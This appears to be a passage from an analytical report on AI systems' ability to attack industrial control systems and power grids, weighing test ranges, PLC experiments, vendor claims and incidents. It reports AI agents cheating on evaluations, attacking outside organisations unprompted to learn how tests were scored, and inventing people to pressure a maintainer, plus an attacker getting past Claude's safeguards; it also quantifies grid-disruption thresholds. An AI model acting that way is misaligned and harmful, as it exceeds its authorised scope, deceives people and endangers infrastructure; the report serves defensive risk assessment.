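In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could not complete the Cooling Tower range. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, this does not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking OT, because it got stuck on the IT sections. In May, a newer version of the model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* This still appears to be the best public result on the range.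 Because ten attempts is a small sample, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

AISI's other range at the time, The Last Ones, has no industrial part. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for its 32 steps. The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. So the version that first solved Cooling Tower was also better at plain IT attacks, which fits AISI's view that IT had been the obstacle. By July, four publicly released models with private weights had solved The Last Ones, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts, as UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records. (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.)

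Both ranges are easier than a well-run real network. They have no defenders or defensive software, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also planted a route through The Last Ones for the models to find.

AISI's next hard range, Zero Energy, has no planted attack route. It simulates the network of a small research company, with security controls that the UK's NCSC helped review. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that went to completion, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

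Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* explains that a misconfigured router helped the models by letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they still had no login. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. The range's computers ran automated protection, but nobody was there to respond to alerts. The median successful run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which would give an attentive security team plenty of time to respond.

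Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

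Zero Energy contains no industrial equipment, so it can't show that the Astra models could run a pump, but it matters to a plant whose controllers are reachable from its office network. The plant's owner may have relied on the office network's security to keep intruders out of the OT, and that security now looks like a weaker barrier than it did in April.

### From a reachable controller to a sustained effect

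Zhou and colleagues tested AI agents that could already reach a controller. They paired each of four commercial PLCs with each of four simulated processes and ran five models three times on each pairing, for a total of 240 runs. In each run, the agent had one hour and 100 actions. It received a description of the process, but no information about how to communicate with the PLC or what each stored value did.

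| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 240 | |
| Found the PLC's service | 191 | 80% |
| Obtained a valid reading | 142 | 74% |
| Got a change accepted | 141 | 99% |
| Changed a value linked to the process | 137 | 97% |
| Caused a disturbance lasting 5 seconds | 115 | 84% |
| Held the full objective for 30 seconds | 75 | 65% |

In 98 of the failed runs, the agent never got a valid reading, and in 62 it changed a relevant value but could not sustain the objective. Only five failed runs got a valid reading but never changed a relevant value. The laboratory PLCs were deliberately writable, so an agent that could read them could almost always change them too. A PLC that restricts changes would presumably have stopped more runs between reading a value and changing it.

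The reading failures depended heavily on the PLC. On two of the four PLCs, agents obtained a valid reading in 118 of 120 runs. On the other two, which needed less familiar connections, they obtained one in 24 of 120, and three of the five models never did. This low success rate is weak evidence that the harder PLCs are safe, because OpenAI's GPT 5.5 met the objective at least once on every pairing of PLC and process. It succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192.

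The 62 later failures came from the process. In one task, the agent had to keep a temperature above 130°C, but a cut-out forced cooling whenever it passed 135°C. In another, the agent had to raise one tank above 85% while holding a connected tank between 45% and 60%. Once agents had changed a relevant value, they succeeded in 11 of 33 runs on the connected tanks, compared with 25 of 34 on a single tank.

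These objectives fell far short of a disaster. The single-tank task required a level above 85% for 30 seconds, and the control program began its emergency response only at 90%, so an agent could succeed without defeating the strongest protection. In a town water tank that takes hours to fill, 30 seconds above 85% would do no harm. No operator was watching the process, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether agents could damage equipment. Their result is good evidence that agents can find and manipulate an unfamiliar process, but weaker evidence that they could wreck one.

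### What better feedback and better tools change

Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, giving agents more information about the process. They used the two PLCs that agents could already read and three of the four processes, with 90 matched runs under each condition. In the second set, agents could also see intermediate physical variables, the state of the control loop and short summaries of recent behaviour. Among runs in which agents changed a relevant value, the share in which they sustained the objective rose from 44.2% (38 of 86) to 64.0% (57 of 89).

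The likely reason is that an agent learns a process by trial and error. Suppose it raises a heater setting and the temperature barely moves. The agent may have changed the wrong value, the heater may be slow, or the controller may be counteracting the change. If the agent can see only the temperature, it has to guess which, and a wrong guess wastes actions or triggers the cut-out. If it can also see what the controller is doing, it can correct its mistakes sooner. The experiment didn't separate the kinds of extra information, so it can't show which helped most.

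For an assessor, this means read-only access is a risk, because an intruder who can change one setpoint is more dangerous if they can also read the plant's detailed monitoring data.

Extra feedback did not help agents with the earlier step of learning to communicate with the PLC, but tools and familiar technology did. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the four PLCs with a software version that used one common protocol, agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs, compared with 57% of runs on the real PLCs. But agents sustained the objective in about half of the runs that got that far in both cases, so easier access to the controller had not made the process easier to control.

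*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) examined the effect of tools more directly. It contains 81 tasks about digital substations, which are grid sites where measurements and commands to breakers travel as network messages. Thirty tasks used configuration files, 30 used recorded network traffic, and 21 required the agent to act on a live device. The live devices were software imitations, not connected to any power grid. An agent that "opened a breaker" had changed a value in the device's memory, and nothing in the test could counteract the change.

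With only general-purpose tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved 96% of the file tasks and 60% of the tasks on live devices. The open-weight model Qwen3.5 solved 81% and 26%. Agents could often list what a device contained but tried to change values that were read-only. Keppler and colleagues also built specialised tools that turn the substation protocols into simple commands and return clearly formatted results. With these, GPT-5.1 solved 98% of the live tasks and Qwen3.5 solved 82%.

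A weaker model with good tools beat a stronger model without them, and somebody only has to write such tools once. The models in this study are also old. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, and the Astra models in Zero Energy built and repaired their own tools as they worked. The 60% score for work without specialised tools therefore probably understates what a current model could do.

### Results from companies that sell security

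Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, published the most realistic-sounding test in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that the firm built a mock factory in its laboratory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, a SCADA system and a robotic arm. The models received the network's address ranges but no engineering documents. They achieved all eight objectives, including moving the arm, though they had to wait for human approval before any physical action. In one run, a model went from breaching the perimeter to acting within the control systems in just over 16 minutes.

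Firewalls and other defences slowed the models or flagged their activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote motor start. But the models often found another way. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer might have done, so the main change was speed.

"Eight of eight" is the number of objectives achieved, and an objective would count as achieved even if a model had failed nine times before succeeding. Help Net Security does not report the number of attempts, so the result shows that each objective was possible in that laboratory but not how reliably a model could repeat it.

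In the same month, the security company Frenos reported a rate of about 90% for something quite different, attack plans graded on paper. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* describes 16,980 tests of ten models, made up of 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 complete attack plans and 576 simulated runs. Three commercial models produced plans that Frenos judged workable in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The best open-weight model from outside the United States reached 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model 5.2%. Frenos supplied information about the target. Some plans still left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have, and either mistake could stop an attack on a live system.

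Frenos did not name the models it tested, so its scores are hard to check. The large gap it reported between commercial and open-weight models is also hard to reconcile with AISI's July finding that the best open-weight models were only months behind on cyber tasks. Frenos may have tested weak or old open-weight models, or its grading may have favoured a certain style of answer.

A 2025 contest of industrial-security puzzles run by Dragos also allows a direct comparison with people. Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that the company's AI agent solved 32 of 34 puzzles, led for a time and finished sixth. The top three human competitors solved 33. Alias Robotics emphasizes how fast its agent scored points early on, which is the most favorable comparison for the agent.

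All three companies sell security products or services, and frightening or impressive results are good for business. That is a reason to ask for the failed attempts, the names of the models and the raw records before relying on a percentage, but not to dismiss the results. Booz Allen's finding that models can cross from IT into OT agrees with the Cooling Tower results from AISI, which has nothing to sell.

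### The tests side by side

| Test | Starting position | Defenders | Equipment | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Inside an office network | None | Simulated IT | Off for American models in July | 7 of 10 for the best model |
| Cooling Tower | Inside a network that includes OT | None | Simulated IT and OT | Not stated | 3 of 10 for the best model |
| Zero Energy | Further inside an office network than intended, with no login | Automated protection only | Simulated IT | Off | 23 of 23 completed runs for two models, none for a third |
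| Zhou and colleagues | Network route to a PLC | None | Real PLCs, simulated processes | Refusals counted as failures | 75 of 240, or 38 of 48 for the best model |
| Keppler and colleagues | Files, recorded traffic or a route to a device | None | Software imitations of devices | Not stated | 86% of tasks for the best model |
| Booz Allen | Address ranges of a factory network | Firewalls and automated tools | Real devices in a laboratory | Not stated | 8 of 8 objectives, attempts not stated |
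| Frenos | Supplied information about a target | None reported | Mostly plans, some simulated runs | Not stated | About 90% of plans for the three best models |

Together, these tests cover every stage from a foothold in an office network to a sustained change in a process, and at least one AI system has got through each stage. Several systems got through stages involving equipment or protocols that nobody had explained to them. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on obscurity, such as an unusual protocol or a few hundred unlabelled values, to keep out an AI-assisted attacker.

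The scores in the last two columns could be too high or too low. Models sometimes cheat on tests, for instance by finding a shortcut to the answer instead of carrying out the attack, and in July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Undetected cheating would make a score too high. Scores could also be too low, because AISI gives a model a fixed allowance of tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes, and expects recent models would do better with more.

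### How quickly the scores are rising

AISI tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a cyber time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The two leading models that followed, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the faster trend.

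These figures are already near the limit of what AISI can measure this way. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Several of the task lengths are also untimed estimates by experts. But other evidence is consistent with these figures. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI on software work, imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months since late 2024. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

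Anthropic had an incentive to present Mythos Preview as a leap, and sceptics objected that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks. It put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. Some of the disagreement arose because people were comparing different versions of Mythos Preview. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic released to its partners in April was much stronger.

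That conclusion applies to exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits to partners who looked for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This question matters less for OT than for modern software. Owners patch old controllers slowly, and Booz Allen's models mostly relied on default passwords, so an attacker may not need a new flaw.

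None of these trends measures OT directly. Cooling Tower went from no completions to three in ten within a month, but two results from one model are too few to show a trend. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that cyber skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. If that is right, skill with industrial controls should rise too, since the agents in Zhou's test also had to write code and correct their own mistakes, but it is unclear how closely it will follow that progress.

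Safeguards can help only for as long as private models stay ahead of open-weight ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put that lead at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Later that month, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber skill during 2027. Running them may cost very little. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at one of its ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, though the cheaper model got less far.

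### Why the rates don't multiply into a real-world risk

Multiplying these results does not give a meaningful probability of a successful attack. The product would be about 9%, from a 30% chance of getting through the network in Cooling Tower and a 31% chance of sustaining an effect in Zhou's test.

Success rates can be multiplied within Zhou's test because each stage counts only the runs that passed the one before. Of 240 runs, 142 obtained a reading, 137 of those changed a relevant value, and 75 of those sustained the objective, so the three rates multiply to 31%. Figures from separate tests can't be combined this way. The 9% counts part of the work twice, because Cooling Tower already includes an attack on OT. It also mixes different models, and a model that is good at one stage tends to be good at the next. Among runs that had changed a relevant value, GPT 5.5 sustained the objective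 95% of the time and the other models 38% of the time. An average of the two rates would not represent a real attacker, who would choose the better model.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt at Cooling Tower had an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, the first failure might alert the owner and end the campaign. None of AISI's published range results account for the consequences of being detected.

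Zhou and colleagues also did not choose their test sites to represent real ones. They gave equal weight to four PLCs, two of them hard to read, and a different choice would have raised or lowered the 31% even with the same models. A real-world probability would also have to account for how many sites are reachable, how often they are attacked and how often staff or independent safety equipment intervene. Leaving those factors out is the same as assuming that every site is reachable and attacked, and that nothing intervenes.

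The tests are more useful for checking individual assumptions about a site. Zhou's results are a direct warning to an owner who relies on an unfamiliar protocol, and Zero Energy is a direct warning to one who relies on a hardened office network. None of these tests has measured how well an AI would cope with an operator who would notice a rising tank, or with a float switch that has its own wire to the pump. AISI says it is working on ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which would begin to fill the gap on the IT side. A drill at the site is still the best evidence for the operator and the float switch.

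## Weighing the real incidents involving AI

Only real incidents show what attackers and agents have done to industrial controls with AI systems, since tests show only what those systems can do. To weigh an incident, an assessor needs to know what evidence there is that AI was involved, and how far the attack got along the four stages from a reachable controller to a sustained physical effect. News reports often cover only one of these. For example, an "AI-assisted attack on a water utility" may mean that a model wrote a script that failed to get past a login page.

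The best evidence that an attacker used AI is a record, such as the attacker's conversations with a model, that more than one party has examined. A credible investigator's statement without published records is weaker, because outsiders can't check it. A sign that an attacker has AI tools is weaker still, as is a responder's impression that people alone could not have worked so fast.

Sabin (2026), in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*, reports that the security company Claroty used AI to recreate six months of research on refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. This matters a lot for judging future attackers, but showing that AI can do this work doesn't show that anyone used it in the attacks that had already hit the same make of equipment.

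AI companies' own reports of incidents carry some weight because the companies can see conversations that nobody else can, but the reports can be impossible to verify. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that suspected Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude for espionage. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed the claim because Anthropic published no technical traces that others could look for.

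### Monterrey

The best-documented case of a person using AI against a utility comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several government bodies and the utility that runs water and drainage in the Monterrey area. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the attacker's materials, including long conversations with Claude, in a publicly accessible place. It asked Dragos to study the intrusion at the water utility. Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

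According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker got into the utility's office network in January and had Claude survey it. Claude found a server that passed data between the control systems and the office and let staff monitor and control equipment. It had been told nothing about industrial controls, but it identified the server as an important target and found that only a password protected the login page. Automated attempts to guess the password failed, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had entered the OT network.

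The attack therefore reached only a system next to the controls. There is no sign that anyone changed a setting or affected the water supply. But only a single password separated the compromised office network from a server that could command equipment.

The evidence that the attacker used AI is unusually strong. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings, banned the accounts and acknowledged that the attacker eventually got past Claude's safeguards. The role of OpenAI's models is less clear. Dragos found that they processed the stolen data, while OpenAI said its tools refused attempts to break its rules. Both accounts could be true if the models refused openly harmful requests but analysed data that looked harmless.

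Dragos concluded that AI had contributed speed and context rather than new methods. The techniques were already public, and the attacker showed no real knowledge of OT. Yet the model identified the server near the controls within hours of entering the office network. A skilled human intruder might have noticed the server too, so the case doesn't show that AI was necessary, but it weakens the assumption that a thief seeking personal data, as this one apparently was, will overlook the controls.

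When Dragos published its findings in May, it also said it had not seen attackers use autonomous AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure. WaterISAC, the American water sector's information-sharing body, similarly told members in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that AI-enabled attacks were "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated" but were making common weaknesses quicker to exploit.

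### The advisory on Siemens controllers

The NSA and four other US agencies published their warning about Siemens controllers on 19 August 2026. The attackers disguise their AI-generated scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. They look for exposed controllers with old software or weak passwords, and refine their methods against particular controller models. They have read and written data on controllers. The agencies judge that the attackers are probably preparing to cause disruption later.

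This puts the attackers at the access stage. The advisory lists equipment damage and safety incidents as possible results, but doesn't report that either has happened. It also doesn't state which values the attackers wrote or whether any machine responded. The lack of reported effects shouldn't reassure owners much, because in laboratory tests by Zhou and colleagues, agents that could get a change accepted nearly always went on to change a value that mattered to the process.

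The evidence that AI was used is respectable but hard to check. The five agencies that signed the advisory can see intelligence and victims' reports that outsiders can't. But the advisory doesn't explain how they established that AI had written the scripts, and it doesn't give the number of victims.

The advisory also doesn't name a culprit. SC Media correctly called the attackers "unspecified", but its next sentence mentioned the separate suspicion that Iran had attacked water systems. Sabin cites the advisory in an article about Iranian hackers. A reader of either report could easily conclude that the agencies had blamed Iran for the Siemens activity. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* put "unprecedented scale" in its headline, but the advisory gives no figure to support this.

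### Agents acting without instruction

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had taken action against outsiders without being told to. There is little doubt that AI was involved, because the organisations were running the agents themselves.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July. METR investigated independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a cyber evaluation had taken part, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests. One of the models published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

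The AISI incident is the most fully described of the three. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, researchers ran seven models on two cyber ranges and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and CPO Magazine notes that this incident, unlike those at the two companies, does not appear to have involved a breach of any outside organisation.

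None of these accounts describes an agent operating physical equipment or entering an industrial control system. The agents reached websites, software projects and other organisations' computers, and the known consequences were limited to these.

In AISI's tests, agents misbehaved in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). These percentages shouldn't be taken as the rate at which agents misbehave, because AISI had switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible within the agent's limits. The runs weren't independent either, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online.

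AISI does not know when the agents understood that their targets were real. That matters for judging a model's intentions, but an owner whose controller received a command from such an agent would have the same problem whether or not the agent knew the controller was real. The agents seem to have acted against outsiders because doing so might help with a task. A control system could be at risk for the same reason, for example if it held a password that an agent needed, though no public case shows this.

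AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer could read the malicious code before accepting it, but many controllers apply a valid change immediately, without anyone reviewing it.

### Physical damage without evidence of AI

The 2026 incidents with the clearest physical effects have the weakest evidence of AI use. Nobody has published evidence that AI was used in the July attacks on US water systems. In October, attackers disabled refrigeration in hundreds of French food shops and spoiled the stock. An engineer quoted in Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* said that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this". Specialists thought the attackers had most likely used traditional methods against devices that didn't need to be online, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack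 raised refrigerator temperatures in French supermarkets*, which relays reporting by Politico Europe.

A computer engineering professor suggested that the French attack might be an AI laboratory's experiment gone wrong, according to Rediff's *Cyberattacks result in food spoilage across European supermarkets*. Head Topics' *نقش هوش مصنوعی در حملات سایبری ایران به زیرساختهای جهانی* reports that French authorities have since blamed a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that Iran denies the accusation. If the French authorities are right, the professor's theory is wrong, but the Iranian unit could still have used AI.

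Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, has found signs that one Iranian group is building AI into its operations. The group appears to have set up software that gives access to several models, and servers probably linked to the group have exchanged traffic with servers that host Claude. Sabin reports that Recorded Future has not connected this infrastructure to the refrigeration attacks or determined whether AI played a role in them. An Israeli incident responder told NPR that AI appeared to be helping Iranian hackers understand the refrigeration equipment. This opinion is informed and may be right, but no published record supports it yet.

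| Incident | Evidence that AI was used | How far the attack got |
|---|---|---|
| Monterrey | Strong: recovered conversations and scripts, misuse confirmed by Anthropic | A reachable server near the controls, but not past its login |
| Siemens controllers | Moderate: statement by five agencies | Access to controllers, with no physical effect reported |
| OpenAI and Anthropic agents | Strong: the companies ran the agents | Outside organisations' computers, with no control system reported |
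| AISI's agents | Strong: AISI ran the agents | Online services and a software project, with no control system reported |
| US water systems, July | None published | Sustained physical effects at some utilities |
| French refrigeration | Weak: one responder's impression and signs of AI tools | Sustained physical effects at hundreds of sites |

No incident in the table combines strong evidence of AI use with a physical effect. Part of the reason may be that physical effects, such as flooded streets and spoiled food, are found at the victim's site, while records of AI use are usually on the attacker's computers or with the AI company. A controller may record that somebody changed a setting, but not whether a model wrote the script they used. Gambit could read the Monterrey conversations only because the attacker had left them exposed. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on a private machine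 would leave no record with an AI company.

The lack of any sign of AI in the French attack is therefore only weak evidence that the attackers didn't use it. But AI isn't needed to explain the attack, since much of the equipment was old, unsupported and reachable. An owner should fix those weaknesses whatever the investigators find.

### How often attacks have physical consequences

The latest annual count, from the Israeli security vendor Waterfall Security Solutions, lists 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, or about one a week. Perhaps 100,000 real industrial hosts are on the internet, so most exposed equipment evidently goes a year without a recorded attack that has physical consequences.

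TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, which reports the figure, defines the category only as attacks "with physical impact". That leaves unclear whether to include cases such as the 2020 ransomware attack that led a company to shut its pipeline while the controllers still worked. It would belong in a count of interrupted services but not in a count of machines manipulated by an intruder. The total also depends on whether a campaign counts once or once per site. A French minister said the refrigeration attack affected about 700 sites, so it could add either 1 or about 700 to a total for 2026.

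The count doesn't separate out attacks that involved AI, so a rise in 2026 wouldn't show that AI was the cause. Sean Tufts of Claroty told Axios that geopolitics was driving more of the increase in industrial hacking than AI was. Iran has been at war with the United States this year, and its hackers have become more willing to cause damage. Motive may also help explain why the 2025 figure was low. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told TechTarget that organised criminals want money and have little interest in hurting people.

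Counting only attacks that had consequences also leaves out preparation. TechTarget reports that Dragos found several hacking groups used to stop at general reconnaissance once inside an OT network but now study how the physical processes work. The attackers described in the Siemens advisory could do this for a year without being counted.

### How secrecy and marketing distort the record

Victims have reasons to keep quiet, and some, like the refinery owner in the Triton case, don't realise at first that they've been attacked. In Mexico, the electoral institute said it had found no breach, the state of Jalisco denied one, and Monterrey's water utility did not immediately comment. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, another industrial security company, told Axios that groups aligned with Iran now say less about their operations too. His company sees more probing of exposed industrial equipment,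 but it can't easily tell how much of that is AI-driven.

Security companies therefore supply much of the public record, and some of them use it as marketing. Gambit released its first findings on the Mexican attacks alongside an announcement of $61 million in funding. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* analyzes the Monterrey case carefully, but its download page advertises the "first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment". It would be more accurate to call this an attempt on the OT environment, because it failed at a login page.

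Details also change as other outlets repeat the story. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the campaign to a small group and counts nine agencies. Check Point Research also counts nine agencies but describes a single operator, while Dragos counts 11 organisations plus the water utility. Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to late 2024 and says Dragos attributed it to a named group. Dragos dates it to January 2026 and says the attacker is unknown.

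Incident databases can make a case look better confirmed than it is. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of a press article, so it is poor independent confirmation. Most public accounts of the Monterrey attack trace back to the files that Gambit recovered, so multiple reports may all rest on the same evidence.

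## Assessing power grids

A power grid stores only a few seconds' worth of energy in its spinning generators, whereas a town's water tank holds hours of supply. Power stations therefore have to match demand from second to second. If an attacker upsets that balance, nobody has time to drive to a site and work a switch, so the grid depends on automatic equipment designed mainly for accidents. An assessor needs to know how much power an attacker could switch, how quickly, and whether the automatic equipment would restore the balance.

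### What an outsider could command

Operators in a control centre can open and close circuit breakers at distant substations, where lines meet and transformers change the voltage. Opening a breaker can cut off a line, a power station or a whole district. Operators can also raise or lower the output of many generators.

Protective relays detect faults and trip breakers without instructions from the control centre. But engineers can often change a relay's settings over a network, and a bad setting may have no effect for months, until a line short-circuits and the breaker stays closed, or a harmless surge makes the breaker open. Altered settings are therefore harder to find than an open breaker, which staff will usually notice quickly. AI systems can already recognise relays as worthwhile targets. Help Net Security reports that in Booz Allen's mock factory, a model with no guidance on operational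 technology identified a protective relay as critical to safety and worked out a possible way to take control of it.

Smaller equipment increasingly takes commands too. A solar inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current the grid uses. The householder, the installer and the manufacturer may all be able to reach it over the internet. Car chargers, electric boilers and data centres can change demand by large amounts, and some owners accept payment to let a grid company switch this equipment off at short notice.

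### From lost power to falling frequency

European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), meaning that the current completes 50 cycles a second. Large generators turn in step with this frequency. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of the generators' own motion, and they all slow down together. The frequency starts to fall at a rate of:

nominal frequency × lost power ÷ (2 × stored kinetic energy)

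Suppose the spinning machines on a large 50 Hz system store 1,500 gigawatt-seconds of energy, and the system suddenly loses 3 gigawatts of generation, about as much as two or three big power stations produce. The shortfall drains 0.2% of the stored energy each second. Because a machine's energy depends on the square of its speed, the machines slow by half that percentage, 0.1% a second. The frequency therefore starts to fall at 50 × 3 ÷ (2 × 1,500), or 0.05 Hz a second.

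When a grid's frequency drops, two automatic protections respond. The first is reserves, which are generators and batteries that hold back some capacity and can raise their output. European rules require the first reserves to start within 2 seconds and reach full output within 30 seconds, according to the German university FAU (2025). If reserves aren't enough, relays cut off blocks of customers so that the rest can keep their power, which is called load shedding.

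The table below assumes 3 GW of reserves that start after 2 seconds and rise evenly to full output at 30 seconds, with load shedding at 49 Hz. All the figures are illustrative.

| Power lost | Stored energy | Initial fall | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GW | 1,500 GW-seconds | 0.05 Hz a second | The frequency stops falling at 49.2 Hz, and nobody loses power |
| 6 GW | 1,500 GW-seconds | 0.1 Hz a second | The frequency reaches 49 Hz after about 11 seconds, and relays cut off customers |
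| 3 GW | 750 GW-seconds | 0.1 Hz a second | The frequency reaches 49 Hz after about 12 seconds, and relays cut off customers |

The amount of energy stored in a grid's spinning rotors changes from hour to hour. Solar panels have no rotor, so a grid that runs mostly on solar power at midday may store much less energy than it does on a winter evening. An attacker who can choose the hour may therefore need to switch less power to disrupt the grid.

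Both protections operated in Britain in August 2019, when a gas-fired power station and an offshore wind farm failed almost at the same time. *Power Cut Statement*, by National Grid ESO, the company that then balanced the British grid, describes how other generators raised their output. That was not enough, and the system cut off power in some parts of the country to preserve the rest, according to Euronews (2019). The company was confident that nobody had attacked it and said the system had worked as planned. An attacker who caused the same two failures would have harmed the customers who lost power but would not have brought down the grid.

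### Inverters and appliances

A loss of 3 GW equals the output of 600,000 home inverters of 5 kilowatts (kW) each. If a manufacturer's server could send commands to all of them, an attacker could shut them off by breaking into that server instead of each inverter. Attackers could also use appliances to increase demand. Switching on 1.5 million heaters of 2 kW each adds 3 GW of demand, which lowers the frequency just as a loss of generation does.

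Such totals overstate what an attacker could do. Switching off an inverter removes only the power it is producing. If the 600,000 inverters are running at a fifth of their capacity on a cloudy afternoon, the loss is 0.6 GW, and at night it is zero. Switching on heaters adds no demand from those already running. Many devices will also be offline, and if the commands take several minutes to arrive, reserves have time to respond. Even if the attack works as planned, load shedding may limit the result to a partial power cut.

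Grid companies plan their reserves around the failure of a few large power stations. Those reserves may not be enough if a supplier's server switches 10 GW of small devices at once. The most useful figure for an assessor is therefore how much power one account, server or software update can switch at once, rather than how many inverters have a security flaw. Suppliers' servers are IT rather than OT, so the results of AI tests on office networks apply to them more directly than the results of tests on PLCs.

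### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power without any sign of an attack. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts (MW) of load and Portugal 5,900 MW. The cascade of failures took about 90 seconds, and restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. According to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*, the board chair of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, said nothing in its investigators' first report indicated a cyberattack.

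This blackout was caused by a voltage problem, which the frequency calculation would not have predicted. An early presentation from EPRI (2025) put the first losses in southern Spain at 2.2 GW over 20 seconds, less than the 3 GW that reserves could cover in the example above. Operators have to control voltage separately in each part of the grid. They do this partly with reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering net energy. When a generator that has been absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage around it rises. If the voltage rises too far, the next generator disconnects to protect itself, and the voltage rises again.

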